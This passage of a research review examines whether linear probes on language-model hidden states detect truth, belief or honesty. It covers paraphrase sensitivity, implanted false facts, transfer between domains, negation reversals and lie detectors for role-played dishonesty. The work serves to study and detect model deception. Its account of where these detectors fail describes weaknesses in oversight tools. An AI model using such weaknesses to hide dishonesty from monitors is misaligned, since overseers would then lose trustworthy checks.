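The near-perfect probes aren't good evidence of a truth direction. In a control experiment, LoRA training left a strong trace in the hidden states whatever the training data contained, and probes detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Zolfaghari argues that this trace is largely distinct from the honesty signal. But the honesty probe's AUROC fell close to chance on paraphrases of the same questions, so it depended heavily on wording. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest versions still represent the right answer.

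*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) does address this, by measuring how strongly a model still represents a fact as true after training on a contradictory claim. A linear truth probe scores statements of the true fact and of the false claim, and the paper computes

$$\text{margin}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\bar s$ is an average probe score and the divisor is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2, the margin is 0.5. Exchanging the true and false statements would turn it into −0.5 without changing any eigenvalue.

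The paper fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on different false facts and compared the remaining margin with how often each resulting model gave misaligned answers to two sets of test questions. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.77, so models that still represented the original fact more strongly tended to be more misaligned. Measuring effective rank couldn't have revealed this relationship, although a correlation across facts doesn't prove that the surviving representation causes the misalignment.

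Fine-tuning can also change how a model encodes truth, which would make a probe fitted before fine-tuning misleading. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) checks for this problem in models trained to accept false facts placed inside a special tag. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6% of conversations in which a user pushed back, compared with 47% to 55% for the trained models. A lens, which translates hidden states into words, produced far fewer words associated with falsity for the trained models. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the drop.

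### Probes on realistic answers

One problem with labelled probes is that researchers often train and test them on artificial statements. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced an influential 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell had used a small neural network as the probe and made false statements by inserting random wrong details, which produced obvious errors such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

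Servedio and colleagues made the task more realistic in two ways. They replaced the random errors with ones that the model itself found likely, and they also collected the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, which GPT-4o mini marked as right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy when the probes trained on one set of topics or quiz websites and classified statements from another:

| Material | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
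| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements with random errors | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Statements with plausible errors | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| The model's own TriviaQA answers | 59.4% | 58.3% |

Plausible errors lowered accuracy moderately. On the models' own answers, the probes were not much better than guessing, since the data was roughly balanced.

However, Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about five times out of ten. They interpret such mixed results as a sign that the model knows the answer but tends to hallucinate, but a model choosing at random between two familiar names would produce the same pattern. Its hidden states might then contain no information about which name is right. The selection also excludes questions that the model reliably gets right or wrong, where a probe might do better.

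The experiment still shows that accuracy on artificial statements can greatly overestimate how well a probe will work in use. Both models are old, and Servedio and colleagues note that larger models might do better.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

A probe trained on one dataset may learn a direction that doesn't work on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred between trivia datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions but generally failed on new kinds of task. It describes most pairs of probe directions as nearly orthogonal, but it applies that term to any pair with a cosine below 0.5, which includes directions only slightly more than 60 degrees apart.

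Cho and colleagues found similar failures. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. The GPT-2 models improved much less, but the reason is unclear because they were both smaller and not instruction-tuned.

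Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because a probe trained on one domain may mix general and specific directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes transferred well between these five but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them.

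The ordinary cosine can also make two probes look more different than they are. Ying and colleagues weight it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the states have variances of 100 and 1 along the two coordinates. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.83, because the states vary so little along the second coordinate that the probes give similar scores.

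The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the probe trained on the test domain was nearly perfect there, another probe with highly correlated scores had to do well too. But computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the new domain, and therefore labels from it.

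One of their datasets instructs the model to pretend to be dishonest, and labels true statements as lies because they violate the user's expectation. A probe that succeeds on both this dataset and ordinary facts must treat false statements as honest in one context and dishonest in the other. The jointly trained probe may therefore detect something closer to whether a statement is appropriate in its context than whether it is true.

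The general directions may also have little influence on the model. When Ying and colleagues added domain-specific directions to the hidden states, the model became more confident in correct answers. Adding the general direction made performance slightly worse.

### Negation

A labelled probe can find a useful direction and still get its sign wrong on related material, such as negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they systematically reversed true and false. Probes from middle layers did not have this problem.

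*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar reversal in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. A probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries separated negated statements the wrong way round, by 1.28 and 1.43 standard deviations respectively. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. The paper suggests that the probe's direction encodes whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not".

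Probes trained on the negated statements were near-perfect in the same base models, although the models answered "False" almost every time. SFT corrected the answers, and the probes remained near-perfect. In this case, fine-tuning improved how the models used information they already represented. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements correctly without fine-tuning. This fits *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

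### Correctness and belief

A successful probe might detect what is true, what the model treats as true, or a property that usually accompanies truth. Testing on simple facts can't distinguish these possibilities because capable models generally get them right. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The paper proposes that the probes detect the model's belief, which would explain why they miss errors the model treats as true. The probe scores predicted whether a model would retract an answer, which supports this interpretation.

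Implanting false facts gives a more direct test, because it changes what the model has learned without changing what is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this through prompts and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Standard probes then often classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. If the probes had detected objective truth, their classifications wouldn't have changed. However, the falsehoods weren't fully equivalent to genuine knowledge, because probes trained specifically to find a difference could still distinguish most of them from true statements. The only exceptions were highly plausible falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning.

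On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that scores based on the models' outputs had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. They conclude that outputs reflect a model's mistaken beliefs but that its hidden states also contain information about correctness. The probes may instead have learned to recognise popular misconceptions, which make up many of TruthfulQA's false answers. That would help explain why probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred so poorly, and why they had little advantage over a model's own true-or-false judgements on standard questions.

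*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may detect coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It found that the direction separating falsehoods that people in an earlier era believed from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Adding a chat template shifted the probe's scores without changing the direction, so a threshold set on plain text could be wrong for a conversation even if the probe still ranked statements correctly.

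The choice of test questions can also hide the difference between truth and belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks consistency with five samples per question. It discards questions where that answer is wrong, because it tests whether probes recover knowledge that the model contradicts while playing a role. On the remaining questions, the default belief is always correct, so a probe could pass by detecting either truth or belief. Only questions that the model consistently gets wrong could show which one it detects.
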